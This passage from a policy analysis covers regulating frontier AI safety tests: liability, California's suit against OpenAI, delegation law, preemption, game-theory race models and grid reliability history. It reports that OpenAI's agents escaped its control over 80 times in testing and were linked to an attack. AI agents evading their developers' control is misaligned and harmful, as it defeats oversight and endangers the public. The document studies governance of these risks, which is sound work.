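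SB 53 was little help. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. That is probably because legislators had narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it hurt no one. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

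Bonta relied instead on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Neither specifies how to test an AI model, so the state must build its case on what OpenAI knew and what it told people. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, that the company broke its own policies, and that its assurances misled the public. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

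*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This defence would be weaker if the law had set rules for isolating and monitoring models during tests, because the court could then ask whether OpenAI had followed them. Without such rules, a judge has to decide afterwards how much care was enough, and one obvious comparison is with what other laboratories were doing.

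But a court can find that an industry's common practice is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tug owners didn't yet supply radios. A court could likewise find that OpenAI should have done more than its rivals did.

The total penalty in California's suit against OpenAI is very uncertain. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The complaint names two OpenAI companies. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted 200,000 misled customers, they would owe $1 billion. A developer can't use a range that wide to decide how much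 to spend on testing.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. This comes closer to what the game requires because it targets the gain itself, but it deters skimping only if detection is certain. A developer that expects to lose its gain one time in four still keeps three-quarters of it on average.

The most useful result might be a court order telling OpenAI how to isolate its test systems and monitor its agents. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers might adopt the same precautions to avoid being sued. Lawsuits can slowly build a common standard this way. But this lawsuit is about whether OpenAI ran its tests safely, so even if the state wins, the ruling might not settle which tests a model must pass before release.

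The suit might also lead companies to test less, or look less hard for incidents, since OpenAI's incidents happened during tests and the state is using the company's own count of them. But the state also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little, which gives companies a reason to disclose more. A statute could resolve this conflict by reducing the penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly.

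### Whether passing the test should protect a developer

Protection from lawsuits could also be a reward for passing the official test. In the game, protection worth *h* to a firm that complies has the same effect as adding *h* to the expected penalty for skimping. Complying is then the better choice against a compliant rival when *e* + *h* is more than 1, and against any rival when it is more than 2. If only regime A offered this protection, every developer would also have a reason to choose A over a regime of its own. But people harmed by a model that had passed would lose their claim for damages.

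A full shield would also give a company little reason to deal with dangers the test doesn't cover. Suppose a developer discovers such a danger after its model passes. Fixing it would cost $5 million, and leaving it would carry a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm, or an expected $10 million. A developer that would have to pay for the harm would fix the problem, while one with a full shield would leave it and save $5 million. Since existing tests are unreliable, developers would probably face this choice often.

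The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval blocks state-law claims over a product's safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the Court barred the patient's claims because the FDA had approved the device after a full review. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and the Court let her keep her damages even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The main difference was that Congress had expressly limited state requirements for medical devices but not for drugs. A federal law on AI testing should state explicitly whether it blocks such claims.

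A limited presumption seems better than full protection or none. A court would presume a developer had taken enough care over the dangers the test covered, and the victim could try to prove otherwise. The developer would lose this protection if it had sent the testers a safer version of the model than it released, or had learned of a new danger and done nothing. In the example, the developer would still fix the problem, because the test didn't cover it.

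Illinois offers narrower protection. Its officials can designate federal rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer that complies with them is treated as meeting the corresponding state duties. This reduces duplication and encourages developers to use the federal test. Because it concerns the state's own requirements, it doesn't obviously protect a developer against an injured person's claim.

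### When punishment is wasteful

The game so far assumes that complying is always better for the firms as a group. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, two developers race through many rounds of work towards a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has won. The simulations use a population of 100 players, who copy successful strategies.

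The results fall into three ranges. When unsafe developers move 50% faster, the ranges are as follows.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| **33% to 78%** | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| **Above 78%** | Safe development | Safe development |

The lower boundary is a disaster risk of 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one. For example, going 50% faster is worthwhile only if the developer avoids disaster at least two-thirds of the time. The upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when its rival is safe. Regulation is needed only when the risk falls between these two boundaries.

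Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher somewhat. In the middle range, punishment generally reduced unsafe development, even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. In the lowest range, highly efficient punishment also suppressed unsafe development that would have benefited the group. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes this as over-regulation of beneficial innovation.

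Rewards that let safe developers help one another speed up didn't have that drawback, because they didn't change behavior in the lowest risk range. In the middle range, however, punishment usually worked at least as well, and a reward helped only if the recipient gained more than the giver gave up. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that sanctions may be stronger when officials can establish early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft.

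The results hardly changed when unsafe developers sometimes got caught and lost everything they had earned in that round, because in a short race the final prize is far larger than the earnings from any one round. This supports using suspensions as well as fines, because a fined developer may still win the race, while a suspension takes away its lead.

The warning about wasteful punishment applies less to catastrophic risks. In the model, the developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody else is harmed, so even a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable. If a disaster also did public harm equal to ten times the combined earnings of two safe developers, with *s* still at 1.5, unsafe development would be better overall only if the chance of disaster were below about 4%, instead of 33%. A nerve agent attack could do far more harm than that. The case for heavy penalties is therefore strongest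 for tests for such dangers, and weaker for tests for ordinary product flaws.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores another way to avoid waste, in which developers choose whether to promise to work safely and face sanctions if they break the promise. A developer whose work carries little risk can decline and keep its speed. SB 53 partly resembles this, but it requires large developers to write a framework. Without that requirement, a reckless developer could avoid the penalty by promising nothing.

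## Who may lawfully choose the standard and change it

A developer that expects a court to strike down a rule has little reason to fear the penalty for breaking it or to expect rivals to follow it. In the two-firm example with no penalty, where both firms start with regime B, Firm 2 should move to regime A only if it is more than 60% confident that Firm 1 will move too. Suppose Firm 2 is sure that Firm 1 would follow a valid rule, but sees a 50% chance that a court will strike the rule down and leave Firm 1 using B. Firm 2 is then only 50% confident that Firm 1 will move, so it stays with B.

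Such doubts can last for years. Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020 to replace differing state rules with one national set, which a private corporation would write and enforce. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has since ruled on the law three times. In July 2026, nobody was yet enforcing the law in some states, including Louisiana and West Virginia, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

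### Choosing between two sound tests

Congress usually leaves technical tests to an agency, which adopts them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a slow procedure in which the agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and explains its final decision. If Congress told CAISI to choose a testing regime, CAISI would have to answer the serious comments and normally issue the final rule at least 30 days before it took effect. A developer that preferred a different regime could then sue.

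The court would strike the rule down if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges applying this test ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave a sensible explanation. A rule can pass even if the judges would have chosen differently. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), officials had cancelled a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because they expected most manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the officials had never considered simply requiring airbags.

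CAISI therefore wouldn't have to prove that A is better than B. It could admit that the evidence doesn't show which is better, explain what is lost when developers use different tests, and choose A because government testers are already doing similar work. The record should include trials of both regimes on the same models, an estimate of what each would cost, and the reasons for rejecting a mixture of the two. It should also explain why CAISI didn't let each developer choose, since that is the obvious alternative and a judge would ask about it.

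CAISI would take a greater legal risk by overstating the evidence for A than by admitting doubt. If it wrote that A catches more dangers but its own trials showed no difference, a developer could use those trials to challenge the rule. Courts tend to defer to agencies that make honest predictions about unsettled science, as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1983 case about storing nuclear waste.

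Secrecy is a harder problem, because courts generally expect an agency to disclose the technical data behind a rule so that people can comment on it. CAISI can't publish its weapons tasks, because they are dangerous and developers could train their models on them. It could publish the method, the pass mark and a summary of the trials, and ask the court to examine the rest in private.

A challenge may also succeed against one part of a scheme. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky held that the racing authority's formula for charging fees, which was weighted by prize money, was arbitrary and capricious. FBT Gibbons puts the fees that prompted the lawsuit at roughly $2 million. The authority now charges per start. A court could likewise strike down a badly designed fee for AI testing while leaving the tests in force.

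When a court finds a rule unlawful, it often cancels the rule for everyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may do this, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they may not, a developer that sued successfully could be exempt while its rivals still had to follow the rule. The rivals would then have good reason to sue too, and successive lawsuits could end the common standard.

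### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The case arose because officials had made herring boats pay for the government-approved observers they carried, although the statute didn't clearly say who should pay. An AI law that put evaluators inside companies without saying who must pay them would invite the same dispute.

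The ruling matters less when Congress clearly gives an agency a choice. If a statute directs CAISI to require "the tests it considers appropriate" for named dangers, a court will check that CAISI stayed within those limits and explained its choice. But if the statute requires tests before "deployment" and doesn't define the word, a judge will decide whether it includes internal use, and will give CAISI's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

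Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raises a similar worry about the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act. CAISI might be able to use its general rulemaking power to make developers act on an unfavourable audit. Bullock would rather Congress expressly gave it the power to do this, because courts have been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

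Congress can delegate the subject to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some limits on the agency's power. The latest major ruling on this is *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a programme that subsidises telephone and internet services. The statute described those services as an "evolving level" that the agency would update as technology changed. The challengers thought this let the agency redefine the programme as it liked. Justice Elena Kagan replied for a 6–3 majority that a programme Congress had limited to a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably tell CAISI to keep its tests up to date, provided the statute named the dangers and set limits.

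### Letting a private body write the test

Congress might want an industry body to write the test, since developers know the most about their own models. The Supreme Court rejected a crude version of this idea in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a statute let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated.

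Congress legislated again, letting boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to an agency that could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the agency made the final decision on prices.

The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *Consumers' Research*. A private non-profit company estimates the cost of the subsidies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses its figures to set the charge that telecoms companies pay. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court held that it doesn't matter how often an agency disagrees with its private adviser, as long as the advice can't take effect without the agency's approval. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further and doubted whether courts should limit delegation to private bodies at all, since the Constitution's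 text doesn't forbid it (Venable, 2025).

The horseracing cases concern how much control a government agency must have over a private body's rules. At first, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the racing authority's rules if they were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking arrangement have upheld it.

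They disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan held for the Fifth Circuit that a private body can't investigate, search, fine and sue people without the supervising agency's approval. That agency, the FTC, can review a fine afterwards, but the fine normally applies in the meantime and many people will settle. Duncan compares this to a city that lets a car club stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the tickets later, where anyone would say the club was enforcing the speed limit.

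The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2025) concluded that the authority doesn't have the final say over either rules or enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control how the authority enforces them. Duncan answers that an agency can't use a regulation to rewrite the division of powers in a statute.

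Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Court gave the other side until 28 August to respond (*Oklahoma v. United States*, Supreme Court docket, 2026). The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the racing authority could keep working in most of that court's territory.

For AI testing, the cases suggest the following.

| What the private body does | Likely legal position |
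|---|---|
| **Proposes a test that CAISI can reject or rewrite** | Lawful |
| **Writes a test that CAISI must accept if it fits the statute** | Probably unlawful, at least in the Fifth Circuit |
| **Tests models and reports to officials, who decide what to do** | Probably lawful |
| **Blocks releases or fines developers by itself** | Appeals courts disagree |

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act mostly reports its findings and leaves any suspension to the Secretary of Commerce, so it should be fairly safe from this kind of challenge. A statute that banned release without a verifier's approval would be more vulnerable. A right of appeal might not save it, since the developer would still lose the time the appeal took. It would be safer for the verifier to recommend a decision and for CAISI to make it.

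Congress could also copy the Securities and Exchange Commission's powers over FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Duncan pointed out that the commission can enforce the rules itself, withdraw FINRA's role and remove its board members for cause. He also rejected a complaint that the racing authority let people regulate their competitors, because the challengers hadn't shown that its directors had a financial interest in doing so. The complaint might have succeeded if the directors had worked for rival stables, and a testing body run by employees of the largest AI companies would be open to the same challenge.

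### Adopting a private standard and its later editions

An agency can also make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, a method called incorporation by reference. American regulations on electrical safety and many other subjects use this method, and a 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical. If an industry body wrote a Frontier Testing Standard, 2027 edition, CAISI, a public agency, could propose to adopt it, take comments and then make it law.

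Suppose the 2028 edition cuts the hours that experts must spend attacking a model from 300 to 150. If the regulation covered "the latest edition", the industry would have halved its own legal duty without any official's agreement. That looks like the delegation of lawmaking to private companies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Carter Coal*. Federal regulations prevent this by limiting an incorporation to the edition officials approved, so CAISI would have to act again to adopt the new one.

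Congress took a middle course for toys. Under a 2008 law, a revised toy safety standard takes effect 180 days after the body that writes it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. This keeps the standard current with little work and lets officials stop a bad revision, but they can also let one through by doing nothing. In the subsidy scheme in *Consumers' Research*, the charge was similarly "deemed approved" after 14 days, but the FCC had already reviewed the figures by then. An AI law would be easier to defend if each new edition of the standard needed a signed order from CAISI, even a short one.

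### Harmonised standards in Europe

In Europe too, a privately written standard needs an official act to give it legal effect. A harmonised standard gains that effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice explain the legal consequences.

The first case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), arose after crushed rock that James Elliott had laid under the floors of a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the building. The contract of sale called for rock that met an Irish version of a European harmonised standard. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it, even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to use it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard didn't settle whether the rock was good enough under the contract.

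If a harmonised standard for frontier models appears, developers that disagree about what its tests require could get one answer for the whole EU. But a developer that followed the standard would not automatically win a dispute with a customer. A hospital, for example, could still argue that the model it bought was unfit for the purpose stated in the contract.

The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and on sale. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court held that the public interest in seeing the law outweighed this objection. It didn't decide whether standards can be copyrighted.

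Public access is a problem for test tasks that developers mustn't see in advance. The Commission could probably solve this by putting the method and the pass mark in the standard and leaving the individual tasks to the testers. The European code of practice avoids the problem for now. It is already public, and these two judgments don't clearly apply to it because it isn't a harmonised standard.

### When state and federal rules conflict

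An American testing standard also has to fit with state law. Congress could set a federal floor and let states add to it, or it could displace state rules on the subject entirely, which is called full preemption. The Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It would not have affected general laws, such as those against fraud, or laws about what happens after a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with a proposed ten-year ban on a much wider range of state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

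The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model meets its safety thresholds. It would clearly have preempted state rules on pre-deployment testing. Its effect on other state laws is harder to predict. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and the Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which were subject to federal rules. By the same reasoning, the draft might have preempted a state law that protects children from chatbots if companies could obey that law only by retraining their models.

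Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of Texas, California and Colorado law, including a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse images. He is more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become clearer. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

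That exchange would give developers most of what they need from a common standard. Results are hard to compare when the tests differ, and a law about chatbots and children doesn't change the tests. Even a federal floor would preserve much of the benefit. If every developer had to take the federal test and California required a second one, the second test would add expense and perhaps delay, which are real objections, but a hospital could still compare the federal results.

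If a federal law preempted state laws for three years from the day it passed, and the federal tests took 18 months to write, developers would face neither state nor federal tests for the first half of that period. State laws should stay in force until the federal test that replaces them begins.

### One test for several governments

Governments can reduce duplication by accepting each other's tests, as many already do for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and practices. A company tests a pesticide once, and each government uses the results to make its own decision.

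AI testing could work the same way. Suppose a shared test finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a weapons-related task from 5% to 12%. If the American limit is 15% and the European limit is 10%, the developer can release the model in the United States but not in Europe. The two governments accept different levels of risk, but neither has to repeat the test. Each also still decides for itself which models to allow, which avoids the objection that it has given that power to someone else.

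Governments can accept each other's test data more easily under regime A than under regime B. Two governments can agree on regime A's tasks and inspect each other's laboratories, but the safety case in regime B depends on the judgement of whoever reads it. Even under regime A, CAISI may be unable to share tasks based on classified knowledge. If governments also accepted each other's verdicts, a developer could take its model to the most lenient government.

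With a single shared test, one government can no longer catch what another misses. If three governments each have an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With one shared test, it is 80%. Real tests overlap, so the actual loss would be smaller. A reasonable compromise is for governments to share a core set of tests and each add one of their own.

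### How often to change the test

A test that never changes is easy to prepare for, but it soon becomes outdated as models improve. Changing it frequently keeps it useful, but developers then have to rebuild their procedures, and this year's results are hard to compare with last year's.

Suppose each revision costs developers and testers *c* in total, and the monthly harm from an outdated test starts at zero after a revision and grows by *a* every month. If officials revise the test every *T* months, the average monthly cost, including harm, is *c*/*T* + *aT*/2. That cost is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*c*/*a*. With *c* at $50 million and *a* at $1 million, the best interval is ten months.

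| Months between revisions | Cost of revising, per month | Cost of an outdated test, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | $16.7 million | $1.5 million | $18.2 million |
| **6** | $8.3 million | $3 million | $11.3 million |
| **10** | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| **24** | $2.1 million | $12 million | $14.1 million |

The figures are invented, but under the formula, if tests went out of date twice as fast, the best interval between revisions would fall from ten months to about seven, rather than to five, because each revision would still cost the same.

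A safety test written into a statute changes too slowly for AI. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues that posed almost no risk. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

Yearly review is closer to the right pace. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act would have required CAISI's director to recommend each year from 2028 whether to update the main definitions. But the law would have stayed the same until somebody acted on the recommendation. Congress could instead require CAISI each year either to issue new tests or to publish its reasons for keeping the old ones. If CAISI missed the deadline, a court could order it to do one or the other.

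An expiry date puts more pressure on officials to act, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. It also tells developers when the rule might lapse, so a company whose model would probably fail the test could wait to release it until then. If the old test stays in force until a new one replaces it, the company gains nothing by waiting, but officials have less pressure to act.

Much of this conflict would disappear if different parts of the regime changed at different speeds. Congress could set who runs the tests, when they happen and what happens if a model fails. A regulation could specify which dangers to test for and the pass marks, which might last several years. CAISI could replace the individual tasks every few months, on dates it announced in advance. Each model would be tested on the version in force when its developer submitted it. The regulation would need to describe the kind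 of task and the level of difficulty. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed could argue that CAISI had changed the rule without asking for public comments.

Some dangers must be addressed before the next scheduled revision. American agencies can skip the comment period when they have "good cause", and workplace safety law lets officials issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once. They are then supposed to adopt a permanent standard within six months. Courts still review emergency standards. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked one that required large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested for it, finding that it probably exceeded the agency's powers.

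Without a power designed for AI, officials have used powers meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration relied on export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and that the company had no procedure for contesting the decision. A testing law could let CAISI add an emergency test immediately, publish as much of its reasoning as security allows, and give the developer a hearing within days. The new test would lapse after, say, 90 days unless CAISI had proposed it as a regular rule by then.

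## When a small number of competitors makes a common rule work

Only a handful of companies will have to take the safety test at first, whoever writes it. Economists have long argued that small groups keep to a common rule more easily, but a small group can also weaken a rule more easily. The American electricity and nuclear industries have tried both voluntary and compulsory safety rules, and their experience helps show when the small size of a group matters.

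### Why a small group might police itself

Ostrom quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people won't act in their common interest unless something makes them do so or their group is "quite small".

A common rule can work better among a few competitors partly because each keeps a larger share of what its efforts produce. Suppose one developer's careful testing costs it $10 million and raises the whole industry's profits by $60 million, because customers trust AI more. If five developers share the gain equally, each gets $12 million, so the developer that did the testing comes out $2 million ahead even if it acts alone. With twenty developers, each gets $3 million, and the one that did the testing loses $7 million.

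Members of a small group can also respond to a breach. If one of two traders tries to free-ride, the other will probably refuse to go along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, however, that a larger group often can't refuse without harming its own interests.

The response matters most when the same firms keep dealing with each other. In the game used earlier to set penalties, two firms get 3 each if both comply and 2 each if both skimp, while a firm that skimps alone gets 4. If they play once with no penalty, both skimp. Suppose instead that they play every year, and both comply until one catches the other skimping, and then neither complies again. Skimping for one year gains a firm 1, but if its rival notices, the firm loses 1 in every later year. Let *p* be the chance that the rival notices, and *w* the weight the firm gives to each year's payoff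 compared with the year before. The expected loss is *p* × *w*/(1 − *w*), so complying is better when *w* is more than 1/(1 + *p*).

| Chance that the rival notices | How much next year must count, compared with this year |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 67% |
| 25% | More than 80% |
| 5% | More than 95% |

A patient firm therefore complies without any law if its rival would notice a breach. But a developer that expects its next model to decide the race gives later years very little weight, and would skimp on testing even if its rivals were certain to notice. The threat of retaliation is also bad for the public, because the firms punish a breach by giving up careful testing altogether. A fine or suspension punishes the offender and leaves everyone else's testing in place.

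### How a small group can weaken the rule

A few companies can quickly agree on what they want from a regulator. If they all want an easy test, few people outside the companies will know enough to object. They may also prefer an expensive test that keeps newcomers out.

Each company may also be too important to punish. If officials suspend one of three equal suppliers, customers lose a third of the supply. With thirty equal suppliers, they would lose only about 3% and could probably find a replacement.

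Large American investment banks had many of the features that are supposed to help a small group keep to a common rule. There were few of them, they dealt with one another daily, and the collapse of one endangered the rest. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others misjudged the risk of a fall in house prices. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites this as a warning against relying on an industry to police itself without government oversight.

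### A race with two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the number of competitors affects safety when nobody enforces a rule. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

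A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if that figure is more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

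The results change when teams know more. The table applies the formulas with *e* set to 0.5. A team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is 1, and skill matters much more when μ is 5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's skill** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **Only its own skill** | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
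| **Everyone's skill** | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled with five teams than with fewer.

The bottom row probably fits frontier developers best, because each can try its rivals' models as soon as they come out. In that row, fewer teams are always safer, but two teams can still face a 42% chance of disaster. Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. With everyone's skill known and μ at 1, five teams with *e* at 1 have an 83% chance of disaster. Either cutting the number of teams to two or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 67%.

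The model also gives a reason to be careful about publishing test results. If a regulator announced how capable each unreleased AI system was, every developer would know exactly how far it could cut safety and stay ahead, or how much it had to cut to catch up. Announcing only whether a system had passed would reveal less. Customers could see the detailed results after release, when the developer had already made its choices about safety.

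The model has no regulator, so it can't show whether a binding rule would hold. It does suggest that having few developers weakens the pressure on such a rule without removing it.

### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

Power companies share a grid, so a fault in one place can black out customers hundreds of miles away. After a large blackout in the north-eastern United States in 1965, the industry formed a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write common rules for running the grid. The council couldn't fine anyone who broke the rules. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), it relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

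By the late 1990s, governments were opening the electricity industry to competition. A NERC panel and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that voluntary rules were no longer enough. NERC asked Congress to make the rules legally binding, but several bills failed.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules and that these violations had contributed directly to it. Two years later, Congress passed NERC's proposed text almost word for word.

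The law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to choose one body to write and enforce the rules. *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*, by the law firm Troutman, calls NERC "the only obvious candidate". NERC's standards bind companies only after FERC approves them. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed. Those 83 became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day (ElectricNet, 2007).

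NERC's maximum penalty is currently $1,291,894 per day for each violation. A thirty-day violation could therefore cost about $39 million, far more than California's maximum for AI developers but probably less than the largest of them would gain by releasing a model a month early. Few cases lead to a formal dispute. Of 1,025 violations that NERC published in one simplified format between 2011 and 2020, all but 44 ended in a settlement.

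At first the new system was too rigid. NERC and its regional partners documented every violation in full, however trivial, and companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008. By October 2009 the backlog was so large that NERC sent FERC a single bundle of 564 proposed penalties. NERC has since concentrated on the violations that pose the most risk. An AI regulator with only six developers to watch would be less likely to have this problem.

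An industry body such as NERC can also write weak rules. After a freeze in Texas in 2011, investigators' findings became voluntary recommendations for power plant owners, according to Utility Dive. Another freeze in February 2021 killed more than 200 people and cut power to about 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, Reuters reported. NERC then proposed mandatory cold-weather rules. FERC approved them in 2023 despite "undefined terms" and broad exemptions, but ordered NERC to fix them within a year, according to Utility Dive. The third version took effect in October 2025, more than fourteen years after the first freeze, according to Power Magazine.

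The evidence on whether compulsory rules made the grid more reliable is mixed. NERC (2025) found that failures of the transmission system were becoming shorter and less severe. But in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), its chief executive told Congress that the overall risk was still rising because demand was growing faster than supply. Power plants also broke down more often in 2025. According to Utility Dive, their forced outage rate reached 9.2%, having rarely passed 8% before. Some of these outages are due to the age of coal plants, which a safety rule can't change. The effect of the rules is also hard to isolate, because nobody can run the same grid without them for comparison.

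The blackout is stronger evidence that voluntary rules aren't enough than later figures are that compulsory rules work. Every company had an interest in a stable grid, yet some still broke the rules. NERC's rules now cover about 1,400 companies and public bodies, far too many for Olson's argument about small groups to apply, so the case also shows that a compulsory rule doesn't need a small group.

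### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

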